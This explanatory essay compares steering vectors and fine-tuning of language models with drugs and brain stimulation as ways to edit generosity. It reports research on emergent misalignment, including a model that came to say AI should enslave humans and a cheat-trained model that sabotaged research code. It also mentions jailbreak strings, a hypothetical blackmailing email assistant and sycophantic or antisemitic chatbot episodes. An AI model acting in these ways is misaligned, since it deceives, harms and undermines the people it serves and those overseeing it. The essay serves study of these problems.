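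### When narrow training changes a whole character

Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors lets developers see lasting changes in a model's character as they develop. They fine-tuned two small models on some datasets that displayed malice, sycophancy or invented facts, and others that contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine and mathematics. The further a model's activations had moved along the vector for a trait, the more strongly the model showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

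Simple arithmetic shows how their method of adding a bad trait's vector during training can limit that trait. Suppose a set of examples is easiest to imitate when a model's activation for sycophancy is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the developer supplies the 4 with a vector instead, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the activation returns to 1 when the developer removes the vector after training. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the method did limit the unwanted traits.

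Such protection matters because narrow training can have very broad effects. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and a version of the paper in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

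In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment in the original experiment apparently came from learning to be the kind of assistant that would secretly give insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

Later work supports this explanation. OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that they associated with a "toxic persona". Steering with it could increase or reduce the misalignment, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely removed it. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, including models with as few as half a billion weights. A lasting change can therefore still be reversed with a fairly small amount of further training.

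In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the problem could also arise when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks like those Anthropic uses in training. In a separate test, the model sabotaged research code, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

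A developer who wants a model to stay generous should therefore consider what reason the training examples suggest for each gift. If the assistant in them always shares its money and then receives praise, the model might learn to share, but might also learn to seek praise, as Ben does when he gives to the beggar. Testing it only on dictator games would not show which it had learned.

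## Where the comparison between brains and language models breaks down

Like a drug, a steering vector works mainly while it is present, usually has a larger effect at a larger dose, and leaves the subject incoherent if the dose is too large. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, go further and call steering "a form of artificial neuromodulation". Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as serotonin, that adjust how large parts of the brain work instead of carrying particular pieces of information.

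The comparison between brains and language models holds only in part. If it held in full, developers should expect steering to work about as well as prosocial drugs have, which is not very well. Some of the differences make editing a model look easier than the human evidence suggests, and others make it look harder.

### Steering as artificial neuromodulation

Li and colleagues studied six conditions inside five models, four of them from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The conditions included how capable the model takes itself to be, how much risk it perceives and how much effort it makes. For each condition, the team wrote 200 pairs of prompts that put the same question in two settings. For example, one version of a mathematics question told the model it was an expert, and the other told it that it was a small model that often made mistakes. The team trained a classifier on the model's activations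 to distinguish the two versions, then steered the model along the direction the classifier used.

Steering a Qwen model with 14 billion weights towards "expert" raised its score on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. Steering a larger one along the direction for effort shortened its answers by 28%, while its accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. The vectors contained no mathematics, so Li and colleagues argue that they changed how the model worked and not what it knew, much as serotonin affects confidence and willingness to take risks. But the gains may rest on few answers, because the percentages match 4, 7, 13 and 14 correct out of 16, and the team used 16 questions in another test.

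The analogy fits ordinary steering in that a drug reaches its receptors whatever the person is thinking about, and steering at a fixed strength adds the same vector whatever the prompt says. It fits less well when Li and colleagues describe the change as one of "gain". Gain multiplies a signal, so a gain of 2 turns activations of 1 and 3 into 2 and 6, whereas adding 2 turns them into 3 and 5. The steering itself only adds, though later layers may amplify some signals in response.

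In the same experiments, the classifier could distinguish almost perfectly between the larger Qwen models writing for a researcher and writing for a five-year-old, yet steering along the classifier's direction alone hardly changed the answers. Finding a direction that represents concern for others in a model therefore may not be enough to increase that concern.

### Receptors and named concepts

No drug specifically targets generosity, and Crockett pointed out that a drug that acts on serotonin changes much besides social behaviour. By contrast, *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists identifying a concept of interest as the first step in steering. This makes editing AI look easier, because the researcher can start with the quality they want instead of looking for a chemical that happens to produce it.

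However, a vector may not represent what its name suggests. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested three models on four kinds of task. They kept the intervention the same and varied only the text that the model read and the point at which they recorded the activations used to build the vector. These choices substantially changed how well the steering worked, and text that displayed the desired behaviour did not always yield a good vector. Li and colleagues expected a model under evaluation to be more formal, but their vector for being evaluated made two models write less formally.

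A developer with a vector labelled "generosity" knows exactly which numbers it contains but has to run experiments to find out what they do, whereas a pharmacist can analyse a capsule to find out whether it contains 100 mg of MDMA.

### Steering as a change of belief

One account of steering has no close parallel in pharmacology. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and prompting both change a model's belief about which concept applies. The concept might be that the speaker in this conversation is a psychopath, for instance. "Belief" here means a probability that the researchers infer from the model's answers. Their formula is:

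log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The odds are the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. The steering strength is m, the vector's effect per unit of strength is a, and the model's initial inclination is b. N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, γ is their weight, and α measures how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. Bayesian statistics describes how evidence should change beliefs. In its terms, steering changes the prior belief and the examples are the evidence.

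Suppose the concept is "the speaker is generous", with b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. A prompt with 16 examples of generous answers contributes √16, or 4, so without steering the log odds are −2 and the probability is 12%. A steering strength of 1 raises the log odds to 0 and the probability to 50%, and a strength of 2 raises the probability to 88%. Steering can also replace examples. Reaching 50% takes 36 examples without steering, but only four at a strength of 2.

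Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the small Llama model that Zhang's team used. They chose five characters that the model would not normally adopt, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 example questions answered in character, then showed it a new statement and asked whether it would say it. They fitted the formula using some steering strengths and predicted the answers at others. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged across the five characters.

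The formula describes average behaviour on yes-or-no questions, and it fails at large steering strengths. In some other models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Using the word "belief" is also an interpretation. The data show two influences that add up in a regular way, which something other than belief could also produce.

If the formula extends to generosity, editing AI looks easier in one respect, because developers could predict the combined effect of a vector and a prompt. Nobody has a formula for the combined effect of MDMA and a good argument. But the formula also implies that a small change in strength can abruptly change how a model behaves, and that users can counteract the vector. At a strength of 4 and with no examples in its prompt, the model in the example has log odds of 2 and is 88% likely to act generously. If selfish examples count as much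 as generous ones, 16 of them would bring the log odds down to −2 and the probability to 12%. A long conversation with a ruthless negotiator could cancel the vector's effect in the same way.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, object that steering and prompting can't be the same thing inside the model. Each prompt produces one particular set of activations, and these sets don't fill the space of possible activations. They prove that, under assumptions that fit most current models, adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation instead of through the person's own motor control.

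The proof rules out only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. So Bigelow's team may be right about how steered models behave, even though prompts and vectors produce that behaviour in different ways. The drug comparison holds up rather well here, because conversation can't put MDMA in a person's blood. The proof also makes editing look harder, because tests of an unsteered model never put it in the steered state, however many prompts they use.

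### A value or a character

The belief account raises the question of whether a generosity vector changes what the model values or which sort of person it portrays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author in *The Persona Selection Model*. The model learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict human writing, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. They think it is sensible to attribute values to the Assistant, as one might to a character in a novel, but riskier to attribute them to the model.

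On this picture, a vector could act in at least three ways. It could make the Assistant more generous, replace it with another character who happens to give money away, or spoil the writing so that the Assistant acts out of character. Some strings of nonsense text trick models into obeying harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues compare this to changing a character's behaviour by "intoxicating the story's author". They don't apply the comparison to steering, but it would suit a vector strong enough to damage the model's prose.

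Evidence suggests that vectors often aren't tied to the Assistant. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's emotion vectors respond in much the same way to the feelings of the Assistant, the user and fictional characters, whereas a person's emotions are normally their own.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports something similar for steering towards pleasant or unpleasant states. Each of seven models wrote short passages about visiting two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, adding the steering vector only during the passages about one of the zones. They switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would like to continue in. In five of the models, pleasant steering made the model favour the steered zone and unpleasant steering made it favour the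 other. The text was the same every time, and the only difference was in the cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the words it has already read.

They repeated the experiment with passages about a visitor called Maya. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits changed the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering the model's own visits did. It also changed the model's prediction about Sam, who had been to neither zone. When Maya and the model both visited in the same conversation, the model gave its own visits somewhat more weight. But it seems to have mostly treated the pleasant state as a fact about the place, which anyone choosing would take into account. A generosity vector might likewise make giving seem the normal thing to do in a situation, without making the Assistant care more.

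Broad effects don't settle the question either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with vectors for five moral concerns shifted 14 models' answers to a standard questionnaire roughly in proportion to its strength. Steering also shifted answers about Schwartz's values and politics, and reproduced a pattern that psychologists find in people, in which concern for loyalty, authority and purity goes with conservative views. These changes are too broad to be just a habit of naming larger sums, but a novelist who began writing a conservative character would change all the same answers.

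A researcher could test what the vector changed by asking the steered model to write a scene in which a miser divides $100. If the vector changed only the Assistant's values, the miser should still keep the money. If he gives half of it away, the vector has changed how the model writes people in general. Drug researchers don't have this problem, because a volunteer who has taken MDMA is still the person making the choice. Developers do, and it may be larger than it looks, because Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything a model does. If some of a model's goals lie outside that character, improving the character would not change them.

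### Learned from human writing

A model's humanlike reactions may be imitation. Claude cheated more when researchers steered it toward "desperate", and desperate people sometimes cheat too. But Claude was trained on many stories in which desperate characters cheat. If it is continuing that pattern, the resemblance is very little evidence of a mechanism that brains and models share. Anthropic's researchers accept much of this. They point out that a model has no heartbeat, hormones or evolved emotional circuits, and they found no lasting emotional state in Claude with their methods.

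A model that imitates human writing would also copy people's mistakes about themselves. Most writing portrays warm people as generous. Borissova's volunteers felt closer to others after MDMA but gave away no more money. A model that had learned from novels might still respond to a "loving" vector by giving more, because it would be following what people believe about warmth rather than what the experiment found. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to be careful about using results from humans to predict models, or the reverse.

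Direct attempts to connect brains and language models are still at an early stage. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) used magnetic recordings from the brains of 12 people who had listened to 60 stories. Andric extracted patterns that varied with the words, found matching directions in three very small language models, and used those directions to steer the models. The most reliable directions concerned how common a word is and whether it is a grammatical word, such as "the", or a content word. Patterns linked to pleasant and unpleasant words were much weaker. The experiment shows that brain recordings can supply a usable direction for steering, but it provides no evidence that people and models share anything like concern for others.

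But imitation may not be the whole explanation. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of the model OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training. The version that had learned only to predict text had a direction for pleasant and unpleasant states, but it hardly affected the model's choice of zone. The effect appeared mainly after a later stage, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. So the model seems to have taken the concept from human writing and learned to act on it through something more like reward. Berg and Kaiser compare this to reinforcement in animals, and stress that the result leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

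Anthropic replies that the argument from imitation doesn't address what matters in practice. A model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever shapes the portrayal also shapes what the model does. An email assistant that blackmails an executive because a desperate character would has still blackmailed the executive. This reply is right about conduct, and it justifies testing and steering these patterns whatever their origin. But we still can't assume that a model will behave like a person in situations that people seldom write about, such as dealing with thousands of copies of itself.

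Developers can also change the text that shapes a model's character, whereas doctors cannot change the books that an adult patient read as a child. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably to the training text. They cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in the early training text made the assistant behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse.

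### Seeing and resetting everything

Researchers can look inside a model far more thoroughly than inside a brain. The first advantage listed in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is that researchers can record how every artificial neuron responds to as many inputs as they like. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of cells.

Experiments on models also have better controls than experiments on people, because a model carries no memory from one run to the next. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a steering experiment that also removed chance by having the model always choose the most probable next word, so only the steering strength could make two answers to the same prompt differ. The researchers also ran the model at a steering strength of zero to check whether the software running the model changed the answers by itself.

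Berg and Kaiser used a control that would be impossible with people. They kept every word of the model's history the same and changed only the cache, the hidden numbers stored alongside the text. To match this, a psychologist would have to change how a volunteer felt about last week's visit to a café without changing anything the volunteer had said, done or remembered there. The result also shows that steering can keep affecting a conversation after the vector is removed, even when the text shows no trace of it. Running the same text through the unsteered model rebuilds the cache and removes the effect.

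"Weight editing" in the table includes fine-tuning.

| Method | Target | Precision | Duration | Reversibility | Quality of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Receptors or transporters, wherever the drug reaches them | Low, because the same chemical serves many functions | Usually hours to days | Wears off, though what the person learned may remain | Good with a placebo, but poor if people can feel the drug |
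| Stimulation | Brain tissue, mostly near the scalp | Moderate, because currents spread and the dose in the brain is uncertain | Often fades soon after the current stops | Usually full | Fairly good with a sham, better with an active control |
| Lesion | Whatever tissue an injury destroyed | Low, because nobody chose the site | Permanent | None, though other regions may compensate | Limited to other patients and healthy people |
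| Steering | Activations at chosen layers | Exact in delivery, uncertain in meaning | While applied, then through the text and cache | Full in a new conversation | Very good: the same prompt without steering or with a random vector |
| Weight editing | Some or all of the weights | Exact record of the change, but behaviour may change broadly | Until someone changes the weights again | Full if the developer kept the old weights | Very good: the original model, or one trained on control examples |

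Steering and weight editing compare well with drugs, lesions and brain stimulation on every count except understanding what the change means. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neurobiology laboratory at Stanford, likewise says that researchers can inspect every component of a language model, but that the principles by which the components work together remain unclear. This access makes it easy to find out that an edit went wrong, but it helps much less with deciding beforehand which numbers to edit.

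### One edit in every copy

People differ, so a treatment that works on average may do nothing for a particular patient. Oxytocin, for example, may increase trust only in distrustful men. Editing AI looks much easier in this respect, because a company has only one model to understand and the edit reaches every copy it runs. The developer still needs to predict how that model will respond to new prompts, but not how someone with a different brain and upbringing will respond to the treatment.

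The same uniformity makes mistakes more serious. If a drug makes one person in a hundred callous, the other 99 can notice and intervene. But if an edit makes a model callous whenever a user mentions debt, every copy will be callous to every such user, leaving no unaffected copies for comparison. Rare faults also matter more. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 conversations, but at 50 million conversations a day, it would occur about 500 times daily.

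Companies have already had trouble with unwanted changes in a model's character. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it flattered users too much. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a brief period when xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Neither case was an attempt to edit prosociality, but a failed attempt could affect just as many users.

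OpenAI could at least restore the earlier version for everybody, whereas a doctor can't take back a drug that patients have already swallowed. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up this protection, because it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. Companies that keep control of their models can also try an edit on a small share of users first. They would have to run this as a real trial, with the unedited model as the control, and decide in advance which results would stop it.
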